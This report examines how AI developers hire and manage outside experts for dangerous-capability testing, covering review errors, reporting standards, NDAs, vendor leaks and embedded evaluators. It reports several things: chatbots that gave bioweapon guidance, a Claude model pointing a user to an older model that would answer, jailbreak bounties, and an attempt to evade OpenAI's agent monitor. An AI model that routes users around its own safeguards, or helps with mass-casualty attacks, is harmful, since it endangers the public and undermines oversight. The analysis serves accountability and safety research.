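The most common check is a second reviewer. The audits show that adding reviewers helps less than one might expect, since each faulty problem in SWE-bench Verified had passed three reviewers. Three reviewers who each independently caught half of all faults would together miss only one in eight, but reviewers who read the same question and the same model solution tend to miss the same faults.

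Later audits tried to make reviewers more independent. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, engineers had to form their own view from the task, its checks and the reference solution before they used the software's analysis, and they passed disputed cases on for further review. Zhai and colleagues had two expert teams repair each faulty question separately, and a third group chose or combined the results. A stricter check would have the second expert answer the question without seeing the key. This costs as much as a human baseline, and the answers can also serve as one.

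AI models have also become useful reviewers, as the FrontierMath correction shows, but they are less thorough than people in some respects. OpenAI's engineers identified overly lenient checks as the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, while the software agents did so in 4.1%. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, lenient marking produces false alarms, while strict marking hides danger, which is worse. A reviewer that mainly catches strict marking would therefore at least catch the more serious error.

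Pay can also encourage accuracy, though an hourly fee rewards time and a fee for each question rewards volume. Epoch has run an error bounty for FrontierMath, which gives people a reason to look for mistakes after the original reviewers have finished. A buyer can also pay writers a bonus for questions that are both correct and hard. A bonus for difficulty alone would reward questions with wrong answer keys, which look hard because correct responses are marked wrong.

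For example, a buyer might pay a question's writer $50 if a second expert independently reaches the same answer, and another $50 if three people from other fields then fail to answer it. A sound question earns $100 if it is difficult and $50 if it is easy. A question with a wrong answer earns nothing, because the second expert disagrees and the non-experts never try it. The scheme still misses errors that both experts make, and it could underpay a writer whose answer is right but whose reviewer is wrong.

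Trials on non-experts also show whether a question measures expertise. If a historian with a search engine can answer it, a model's correct answer adds little to what the internet already offers. Google made a similar argument about Esvelt's conversations, and these trials let evaluators test such claims instead of relying on a biologist's impression of what is easy to find. But evaluators then have to show hazardous questions to more people.

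Larger baselines are less affected by one person's unusually good or bad performance. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented group of 15 experts who average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 72%. A model that scored 70% might or might not be better than the average expert. With 60 experts, the interval would narrow to roughly 57% to 67%, and the model would be clearly ahead. At the $100 an hour that OpenAI has paid, 60 experts working for five hours each would cost $30,000. A larger group doesn't correct for biased recruitment, though, and 60 virologists from one network could have the same gaps in their knowledge.

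### What developers disclose about their experts

Readers of a system card can judge the experts' work only if the developer describes it. STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, lists what a developer should publish about each chemical or biological benchmark. Its authors come from organisations including METR, SecureBio and the research centre GovAI, and they consulted 23 outside experts, some of them at AI companies. Each of its 28 criteria has a minimum, which earns half a point, and a fuller version, which earns a whole one. Several concern experts:

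| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key or grading criteria | Who wrote them, with qualifications and affiliation, or the name and makers of a public benchmark | Any independent checks, and what happened to ambiguous questions |
| Graders | Qualifications and affiliation | Number, recruitment and any training |
| Grading | The instructions, and whether graders worked blind | Graders per answer, and how they settled disagreements |
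| Agreement | Whether it was high | A statistic such as Cohen's kappa, or an explanation of why none is suitable |
| Human baseline | Number of people and their qualifications | How the evaluator recruited them, and any likely bias |

STREAM covers the reporting of a test, not its quality. A developer could describe its question writers perfectly and still have a wrong answer key. Version 1 also leaves out red teaming and uplift studies, where hired experts do much of their work.

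Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria, apparently because some of the standard's 28 are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. Sixteen of the 23 were met at least in part by one or more reports, but only eight were met in full by any report. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

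Individual tests did worse than that combined total. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its best-documented test, while Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. These companies' reports were among the most detailed available at the time. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no public information on whether four of the eight developers they examined (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had tested for biological risk.

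Some omissions affected what readers could conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for the same six tests, the model scored higher than the experts on three and about the same on the others. One comparison was uneven because the virologists had taken a harder version of the troubleshooting test than the model had.

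OpenAI's report did not show o3's improvement over its predecessor, o1, on that same test because OpenAI used the easier version, where the model picks a single correct answer. Both models scored 59%. SecureBio later ran the version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The recommended method for the test had not yet been published when OpenAI wrote its report, so OpenAI did not ignore it.

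Reed, McCaslin and Righetti helped write STREAM, so they were marking developers against their own standard. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment and accept that reasonable people could score some criteria differently. Their results cover three reports from early 2025, and they thought reporting was generally becoming more detailed.

A sample question or grading guide might help an attacker, so developers can have good reasons to leave such details out. STREAM lets them do so without losing credit if they share the details with an independent body, such as AISI, and print a statement from that body in the report.

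## What must hired experts keep secret, and what leaks?

An expert who tests an unreleased model usually signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which may cover the model, the hazardous material it produces and the test questions. She may also know secrets from her own job that she must keep for her employer or clients.

| Secret | Who suffers if it leaks | How long it needs protecting |
|---|---|---|
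| The unreleased model: access to it, its abilities, the developer's plans | The developer, and the public if the model is dangerous | Usually until release |
| Hazardous content: dangerous answers, and jailbreaks that produce them | The possible victims of an attack | Jailbreaks until the developer fixes them, dangerous biology indefinitely |
| Test questions and answer keys | Evaluators, and everyone who relies on their results | As long as the test is in use |
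| Information from the expert's employer or clients | The employer or clients, and the expert if they sue | As long as the law or her contract requires |

A blanket NDA applies the same terms to all confidential information, although a release date stops being sensitive at launch and a dangerous protocol could still help an attacker ten years later. The parties' interests also conflict, since news that a model's safeguards are weak may hurt the developer's sales but help its customers and regulators.

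### What the contracts cover

OpenAI told applicants to its red-teaming network that membership would not stop them from publishing their research or taking other work. It also warned that projects would often be under NDAs or "remain confidential for an indefinite period". A virologist in the network can therefore keep publishing papers about viruses, but it is less clear whether she could ever publish a model's answers to her questions about them. OpenAI gave no end date for the confidentiality and no list of what members may reveal after a model's release. OpenAI publishes many of the findings in system cards and blog posts, but it chooses which ones.

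SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts* (2023) reported that members would remain anonymous. OpenAI's call for applications contains no such rule, and Murgia had already named 14 of the people who tested GPT-4.

OpenAI's biology bounty, which pays vetted outsiders for jailbreaks, has stricter terms. Its NDA covers all prompts, the model's answers, the findings and every communication with the company. OpenAI (2025) set these terms for the round that opened in July 2025, and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026) repeats them. Keeping a working jailbreak secret makes sense, but a participant who reports one also can't say publicly that the company's fix is poor, because their exchange about the fix is confidential.

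Confidentiality clauses in vendors' contracts can hide ordinary working conditions. Victoria, the contractor who described cuts to the time allowed for each task, asked bianet to withhold her real name because of such clauses. Clients have good reason to protect their prompts, but people who rely on the resulting data would want to know that the workers had to rush.

Organisations can negotiate more freedom than individuals. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard NDA and published its own report. OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without safeguards and access to its raw reasoning. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report. Sato, writing for METR, listed what it had removed from its earlier report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context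 about an interim report. He said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. Readers can't verify that, but they know which subjects are missing, which is more than they learn about an individual's work under an NDA.

### What David Relman could not say

In the summer of 2025 an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a chatbot before its release. The chatbot explained how to make a notorious pathogen resist treatment, release it in public and avoid being caught. Relman was shaken, and told the New York Times that it was answering questions he "hadn't thought to ask it". The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient. His confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the product.

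Relman also chose to keep some details from the public. He asked the newspaper not to print the pathogen's name or other specifics because he feared inspiring an attack. He would presumably have kept them secret even without a contract.

The case for hiding the product's name is weaker. Naming it might have told an attacker which chatbot to use, a serious concern until the company changed its safeguards. But there are only a few leading chatbots, and an attacker could try them all. Naming the product could also have been unfair to the company, since Relman had tested a version that the public never got. And a company that expects its testers to criticize it publicly may hire less critical ones.

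Because Relman did not name the company, nobody outside it could check whether its new safeguards worked, and no company had to answer him. By contrast, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each responded to the conversations that Kevin Esvelt shared with the newspaper. They and Esvelt disagreed about how dangerous the answers were, but readers could compare the two sides. Esvelt's examples came from publicly available models, so a scientist with an ordinary account could tell the public more than one hired to look for danger before release. By April 2026, more than six months after the test, keeping the name secret mainly protected the company.

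Hazardous details need to stay secret even after a company fixes its model. According to Esvelt, Anthropic changed Claude's filters so that it would refuse to discuss a particular agricultural threat. When the Times asked about the same microbe, Claude refused but suggested switching to an older version, which discussed it in detail. Anthropic said this was intentional, because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. Publishing the original conversation after the fix would still have shown people what to ask the older model.

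Experts can also take their findings to the government. In 2023 Esvelt used ChatGPT to plan a dangerous pathogen, and a colleague carried a box of the unassembled materials into a White House meeting on biological risks. Officials could see the danger without the public learning how to make the pathogen. This route depends on officials who can judge the evidence. The Times reports that several leading biosecurity experts left the executive branch in 2025 and were not replaced.

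### Leaks at the vendors

Expert-data vendors hold confidential material from competing developers, so a single mistake can expose several of them. In 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in documents that anyone with the link could open. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. Outsiders could also have edited some of the files.

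People can also carry documents from one vendor to another. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports Scale's allegation that a former executive downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, some about Scale's strategy for a large customer, and shared them with Mercor, his new employer. The claims are unproven and concern business plans, but hired experts also move between competing clients.

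Mercor suffered a larger breach in the spring of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, traces it to LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. A hacking group planted code in the library to collect login details. Developers removed the code within hours, but programmers typically download the library millions of times a day, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Another gang, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and secret projects remained unconfirmed.

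After a data breach, Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Contractors also sued, and by April 22 Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to Bindley's Wall Street Journal report *USA* (2026). The plaintiffs said the breach had exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Mercor strongly disputed their claims.

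Mercor supplied participants for Anthropic's 2025 trial of bioweapons planning, and a screenshot taken during that kind of work could show the task, the model's answer and the person's identity. There is no public evidence that the breach exposed any such material. But the software a vendor uses to monitor its contractors creates a second copy of whatever they see, which the vendor must also protect.

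### A contractor's login and a guess

In April 2026, information from the Mercor breach helped outsiders reach Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), members of a private online forum were using the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group guessed the model's online location using details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor.

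Both accounts rely on Bloomberg, whose source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration. The source said the group had avoided offensive uses and could reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and that it had no indication the activity went beyond the vendor.

The details taken from Mercor probably looked harmless on their own, but they became useful with a working login. An NDA doesn't prevent that kind of leak if the contractor is willing to break it. David Lindner, a security officer at Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos through the companies Anthropic had admitted, and that this made a leak almost inevitable.

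Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, through carelessness or on purpose, and that these chances are independent. With 19 people, the number of biologists who tested GPT-5 through the API, the chance of at least one leak is about 2%. With 400 it is

1 − 0.999^400 ≈ 33%,

and with 3,000 it is about 95%. The 1 in 1,000 is invented, but the pattern holds for any small risk. Adding testers raises the chance of finding a rare flaw, and raises the chance of a leak in the same way.

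### Material from earlier jobs

Experts are valuable for what they have learned at work, much of which belongs to somebody else. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* summarises a Wired report that OpenAI and the vendor Handshake AI had asked contractors for real files from past or current jobs, including documents, spreadsheets and code. Contractors were to pair each file with the request that led to it, such as an instruction from a manager. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to measure how well its models performed the same tasks.

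OpenAI told contractors to remove personal, proprietary and confidential information before uploading material, and gave them a ChatGPT-based tool to help. Lawyers quoted in the report warned that this relies heavily on each contractor's judgement of what is confidential, and that removing obvious details can leave others embedded in code or structured data. The former employer can't object because it doesn't know about the upload.

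The project concerned office work, but the same problem could be worse in dangerous-capability evaluations, especially in cybersecurity. When a firm such as SpecterOps bases a test scenario on its work for a real client, it can easily change the client's name, but an unusual arrangement of machines and software might still identify the client and reveal an unfixed weakness. If a scientist who has worked on classified programmes marks a model's answer as correct because of something she learned there, she confirms secret information without writing any of it down. She may have to decline the question, and then the test loses the person best able to grade the answer.

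### Test questions in training data

A test question can reach a developer's training data by several routes. The evaluator sends it to the model through the developer's servers, which may keep a record. Scale AI's rules for its public rankings guard against this route. A data breach at a vendor can also expose the question. An expert who wrote it for one client may write a similar one for another, especially if she is paid per question.

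Leaked questions can make a model look more or less capable than it is. Suppose a model could answer half of a 300-question test without any leak. If 60 questions have leaked with their answers and the model has memorised them, it gets those 60 right and half of the other 240, so it scores 60% instead of 50%. But if the developer has used leaked questions as examples of what to refuse, the score could fall while the ability remains, which is the more dangerous mistake.

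Evaluators can check for memorisation by keeping some questions back. A reserve of 50 questions is too small to detect the ten-point distortion in this example, because at a true accuracy of 50% the score's margin of error is about 14 points. With 200 questions, the margin is about 7 points. If each question takes an expert four hours to write at $100 an hour, the larger reserve costs $80,000. Once the evaluator sends the questions to the developer's servers, they no longer work as a check unless the developer agrees not to keep or train on them.

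### The advantage of seeing a model early

Ahmad and colleagues warn that their own company's red teaming can create an information hazard. Revealing a little-known jailbreak, for example, could help people misuse the model sooner. They recommend controlling the information, strictly restricting access, and disclosing findings responsibly.

Early access may also give testers an unfair advantage, which Ahmad and colleagues call "picking early winners". They say the problem needs addressing but propose no specific remedy. OpenAI's rule against conflicts of interest helps only partly, because almost any active specialist could gain from knowing what the next model can do. A biologist could prepare experiments around it, and a security consultant could plan new services.

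Early access to a model can be very valuable. Mozilla said it had used the Mythos preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Anthropic gave organisations this access so they could secure their systems, but one of them was CrowdStrike, which sells security products and competes with firms that may have had to wait. An NDA stops a tester from publishing first, but she can still prepare privately for release day. Requiring testers to disclose early access in later papers, and to wait a few months before publishing work based on it, would reduce this advantage but not remove it.

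### Splitting, supervising, clearing and publishing

Evaluators can limit what each person knows by splitting a task, as OpenAI did in its GPT-4 study and Active Site did in its laboratory trial. This works better for participants than for graders. A grader who sees only one step of a plan can't judge whether the steps fit together. Similarly, a question writer who doesn't know the threat model can't notice that the model leaves out an important stage. At least one expert therefore still has to see everything.

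In a supervised environment, experts work on machines the evaluator controls, either on site or through a remote session that prevents copying. This would have avoided Scale's open documents, and a login tied to one machine would have been harder to share than the one used to reach Mythos. But Relman was working in his home office, and the GPT-4o testers came from 29 countries. Bringing people like them to a secure room for 20 hours of work might cost more than their fees, and many would decline. The cost seems justified for the most hazardous biological work, but probably not for a broad search for unexpected faults.

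Security clearance, a government's formal vetting of a person, allows experts to use classified information and adds criminal penalties for leaking it. Clearance often takes months, and some outside evaluators have had only a week with a model, so a developer would have to rely on people who already have clearance. Governments also mostly clear their own citizens. Vetting a biologist doesn't prevent attackers from stealing secrets through a compromised software library at her employer.

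None of these measures would have helped Relman, whose problem was too much secrecy. A contract could instead set different confidentiality terms for different kinds of information. Security researchers commonly give a software maker a fixed period to fix a flaw before they publish it. Google's Project Zero, for example, allows 90 days. An expert testing for biological danger could similarly have the right, after 90 days, to name the product, describe the problem in general terms and say whether she thinks the fix is adequate, while the hazardous details stay confidential. The developer could ask her to remove particular passages, giving its reasons, and a body such as AISI could settle disputes.

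Under those terms Relman could have named the chatbot by the end of 2025. The company would have had time to respond, and the public could have asked it about the safeguards he found insufficient. Developers might object that an expert who misjudges a risk's severity could do lasting damage to a product, which is a good reason to publish their reply alongside the expert's findings. The right would be worth less to experts who hoped to be hired again, since the developer could stop inviting them.

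## Who chooses the experts, and can their findings count as independent?

The company that contracted microbiologist David Relman to test its chatbot picked him over others in his field, decided which version he would see, and limited what he could say afterward. The choice of expert and version matters most when experts find nothing, because outsiders can't tell whether they tested for the right things.

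### What the developer decides

OpenAI makes nearly all the decisions in its red-teaming network, and each one can affect what testers find or what others learn about their findings.

| Decision | Who makes it | How it can affect the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins | OpenAI, from the people who apply | Specialists it turns down never test a model |
| Who works on a project | OpenAI, which picks the "right fit" | A critical member may stop getting invitations |
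| What to test | OpenAI's staff at first; testers can then narrow or widen the list | Testers may spend their hours on the wrong danger |
| Which model version and interface | OpenAI | Refusals or a basic chat window can hide an ability |
| How long | Each member agrees their hours with OpenAI | A few hours leave no time to follow up a worrying answer |
| Whether an answer is acceptable | OpenAI, under its own policies | A tester may think an answer dangerous and OpenAI may disagree |
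| What the public learns | OpenAI | Readers see the examples that the company selects |

Outside testers choose how to question the model, but they may never get to test some subjects. Ahmad and colleagues note that a company may use its own staff where legal concerns or intellectual property make outside testing impractical.

An expert network can also become less critical without anyone intending it. Suppose 20 of its 100 members judge models harshly. After each campaign, staff stop calling half of the harsh judges, who seem difficult to work with, and a tenth of the others. After three campaigns, two or three harsh judges and 58 others remain, so the share of harsh judges has fallen from 20% to about 4%. OpenAI says it emphasises new perspectives in later campaigns, which would slow this drift, but outsiders would need figures on who gets called back to know by how much.

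### Nathan Labenz's account

In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan Labenz, an early tester of GPT-4, described what happened when he took his concerns beyond the staff running the programme. He told the story in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, its chief executive. He is the only source for this account, including the words he attributes to OpenAI.

Labenz's company, Waymark, was an OpenAI customer, and in August 2022 OpenAI gave him an early look at the model. He thought the staff he spoke to underrated it, asked whether he could join a safety review, and became a red-teamer. By his count there were about 30 testers, half of them active, and most had little skill at prompting. OpenAI gave them little guidance or feedback. Labenz says he worked on the model without pay for two months at 80 hours a week, about 700 hours in total. The testers Murgia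 interviewed spent between 10 and 40 hours each.

The first version he tested tried to satisfy any request. When he played an extremist who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them. OpenAI later supplied a version that it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but that version also failed to refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible.

Labenz told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4 because he expected the good to far outweigh the bad. He also told the company that it did not have the model under control and that the next generation might be too dangerous to release without advances in safety. He asked whether OpenAI had set conditions for the release, and staff said they couldn't discuss it.

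He then consulted friends in AI safety research, who suggested talking to OpenAI's board. The board member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Another red-teamer he had consulted told OpenAI's staff, who called Labenz to a video meeting. They said, as he recalls it, "We've heard you're talking to people outside of OpenAI", and removed him from the red team. When the board member looked into the matter, staff told her that he could not be trusted. She thanked him for his feedback and said she would handle it internally.

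If Labenz's account is accurate, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to act, because GPT-4 was secret and he had discussed it with friends outside the company. The NDAs that OpenAI later used for its network would normally forbid that. But a board member isn't an outsider, because the board oversees the company's management. It is unclear from his account whether OpenAI removed him for talking to his friends, to the board, or both.

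The company's handling of the complaint is a problem in either case, because it left the tester with nobody neutral to appeal to. The staff whose work he had criticised decided whether he could continue and also advised the board on whether to believe him.

Labenz later gave OpenAI a good deal of credit for releasing ChatGPT with a weaker model first, which reassured him, and for committing to independent audits. He also says he kept quiet for a year partly because he worried about damaging his relationship with the company, although he had taken no fee. He recommends that testers write protections into their agreements, and that governments stop developers from cutting off red teams for reporting concerns.

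### Does hiring outsiders reduce conflicts of interest?

Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI write that independent experts strengthen trust in test results by "reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest". This is partly convincing. An employee's salary, and often the value of their shares, depends on the company's success, while a biologist who works 20 hours at $100 an hour earns $2,000. Most professors can afford to lose that, so they can say what they think of the model.

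OpenAI's open call describes its red teaming network as a "complement" to outside checks such as third-party audits, and OpenAI doesn't claim that the network is itself an audit. Ahmad and colleagues also list third-party assessments as a separate tool. They say that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some way of holding people accountable for the risks it uncovers. Outside testers don't have the conflict of interest that comes with a salary from the developer, but the developer still selects them and handles their findings.

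Specialist organisations have more standing than individual experts, and some can negotiate the right to publish. But their work depends on access to models, so they have to stay on companies' "good side", as Lawrence Chan told Axios. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power between developers and evaluators, with no uniform rules. Part-time experts may therefore be freer to report a problem, while organisations are better placed to make a developer respond to it.

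Dependence on the developer doesn't discredit every finding equally. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. An independent team would raise the alarm 80% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were not. A team that the developer selected is slower to raise the alarm, with rates of 40% and 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much a reader should believe each team:

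| Report | Chance that the model is dangerous, after an independent team's report | After a developer-selected team's report |
|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | 77% | 90% |
| "No danger found" | 9% | 21% |

A developer's own team is much more convincing when it warns of a danger than when it reports none, because it is reluctant to give warnings. Relman's warning is more credible because the company he criticised had chosen and paid him. A developer does well to use its network to look for problems, but readers should discount the network's clean results when the developer cites them as evidence of safety.

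### What developers have promised in writing

A developer could promise in its published safety policy, or framework, not to interfere with outside findings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria. All 12 scored 0% on one of them, a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

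Amazon's framework describes a "strong network of internal and external red teamers", some with deep knowledge of the relevant risks, and calls them critical for spotting new abilities early. SaferAI gave the framework 10% for open-ended red teaming by third parties, meaning it barely acknowledges the criterion. Amazon had not committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk or described the outside team's methods or expertise. The framework scored 0% for feeding red-teamers' findings into Amazon's risk models, and 25% for having outsiders check those models.

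SaferAI gave Amazon an overall score of 18%, which was also the median. That score reflects very little about the network, because SaferAI gives third-party red teaming only 1.5% of the total weight. Full marks for it would have raised Amazon's score by just over one point. No developer scored above 10% for finding unknown risks, and SaferAI credits Amazon with being more aware than most developers of what expert testers can discover.

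SaferAI scored only what the frameworks promise, so low scores don't show that Amazon's experts do poor work. High scores don't show that a developer's experts are good either, because, as SaferAI points out, its method would not detect a developer that commits to outside audits and then chooses auditors who lack expertise or independence.

SaferAI has its own conflict of interest, which it discloses. It helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that received the highest score for external audits, 90%. The score may be fair, since G42 promises annual external audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic scored 75% for reviews about once a year, which check whether it follows its procedures but not whether the results are sound. SaferAI scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

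### What the rules ask for

The most detailed requirements are in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Two parts of the code cover the people who test a model, and the standard is higher for outsiders.

For the developer's own evaluations, signatories promise teams that combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. Someone can qualify with a doctorate or equivalent research experience, a published evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. A hired virologist would easily qualify, provided that someone else on the team had machine-learning skills.

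The code also requires evaluations by independent outsiders, who must have significant expertise in the risk domain, skill and experience in evaluating models, and adequate information security. A virologist who has never tested a model would not qualify on her own, but an organisation such as SecureBio should. The combination of domain and evaluation expertise is scarce.

It also makes an exception for that scarcity. A developer may go without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. A second exception covers models that are similar to, or safer than, one already assessed. The first exception is reasonable when qualified people are unavailable, but the developer runs the search, and offering an unattractive contract could also leave it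 with no suitable candidates.

Signatories also promise not to store or analyse an outside evaluator's test inputs and the model's answers without permission. Members of a red-teaming network, however, give the developer both their questions and the answers. Good red teaming for product improvement may therefore fail the code's standard for outside evaluation, even when the testers are experts.

California's SB 53 takes a lighter approach. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they break it, although SaferAI notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty also depends on what the developer chose to promise. Amazon's praise for its network, for example, commits the company to almost nothing, so it would be hard to violate. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed in 2025 that AI auditors enrol with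 a state agency, which would create a public list of auditors but leave developers to choose among them.

The White House accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, commits its signatories to the least. According to NPR, the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can compel a company to explain why it considers its chosen evaluator independent. On an ordinary reading, a red-teaming network wouldn't fulfil the pledge, because biologists who question a model for 20 hours would see little of the company's safety practices, such as how it decides whether a model is ready for release.

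### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer with much the same access as employees. They can watch training, question staff and read internal documents, so they depend less on the developer to choose what they see.

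Anthropic's first choice showed how hard it is to find an evaluator without ties to the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025, which gives Accenture a further reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. A data vendor has a similar conflict when it tests a model for one of its training customers. Evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

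In mid-October Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access. They received company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

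This goes further than METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report, in which METR criticised a case that Anthropic had made. METR also saw internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, none of them public, and it tried to mark the conclusions that relied on this evidence. But Anthropic had largely chosen the material. People who work in the building and use the internal tools have a better chance of finding something that nobody thought to show them.

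Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three levels, and the differences in publication rights are large.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders see | Who decides what they publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's red-teaming network | The model version and interface that OpenAI provides | OpenAI, under an NDA |
| Anthropic's lowest level, which includes SecureBio | What a narrow review needs | Anthropic, which must give permission |
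| Anthropic's middle level | More information | The evaluator |
| Anthropic's highest level, so far only METR | Nearly what an employee sees | METR, though Anthropic can ask it to remove a few kinds of information |

At the highest level, Anthropic has given up the right to block publication. It can ask METR to leave out customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture, but METR can then tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it agrees with the removal. This gives METR more independence than it had with its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which needed OpenAI's approval.

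SecureBio has the expertise needed to evaluate dangerous capabilities in biology, but it has much less freedom to publish than METR because Anthropic controls publication. There is good reason to check a biological report for hazardous details before publication, but that only requires a right to remove those details. A right to refuse permission also lets a developer withhold the conclusion that its model is dangerous. Anthropic could give SecureBio the terms it gave METR and add hazardous biology to the list of things Anthropic can ask to have removed.

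Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that they would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors regulators place in large banks, and Krell replied that banks get whole teams with rotating staff. John Strand, who owns the firm Black Hills Information Security, called the announcement the best news he had seen all week. Both work for companies that sell security services, so neither is a neutral judge of how much outside testing a developer needs. Krell's point about numbers is still strong, because the team can't assess material it has no time to read, just as it can't assess material a developer withholds.

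Bank inspectors also have powers that METR lacks. A bank can't decline a visit from its regulator, while Anthropic volunteered for this arrangement. Funding is also unsettled. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that "the problem, as always, is money". Anthropic has discussed pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs, which avoids a financial tie but limits the work to organisations with generous donors.

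OpenAI has been slower to embed outside evaluators but has allowed at least one thorough test. METR announced on October 22 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, had spent three weeks trying to get past the system OpenAI uses internally to monitor its agents. They found several new weaknesses and published the work. They did this without being embedded, which suggests that narrow access can be enough when evaluators know what they are looking for.

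The same month, OpenAI dismissed three employees who it said had broken its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. It says it is committed to embedding outside assessors and was completing contracts with them, with details to follow within weeks.

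The public can't yet tell which side is right, and both could be partly right if the employees gave evaluators something that OpenAI's rules covered. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If he is right, their fear would make any embedded evaluator OpenAI appoints less effective, because METR's proposed method for investigating incidents includes interviewing employees, and even an evaluator with full access to documents needs someone to tell her which ones to read.
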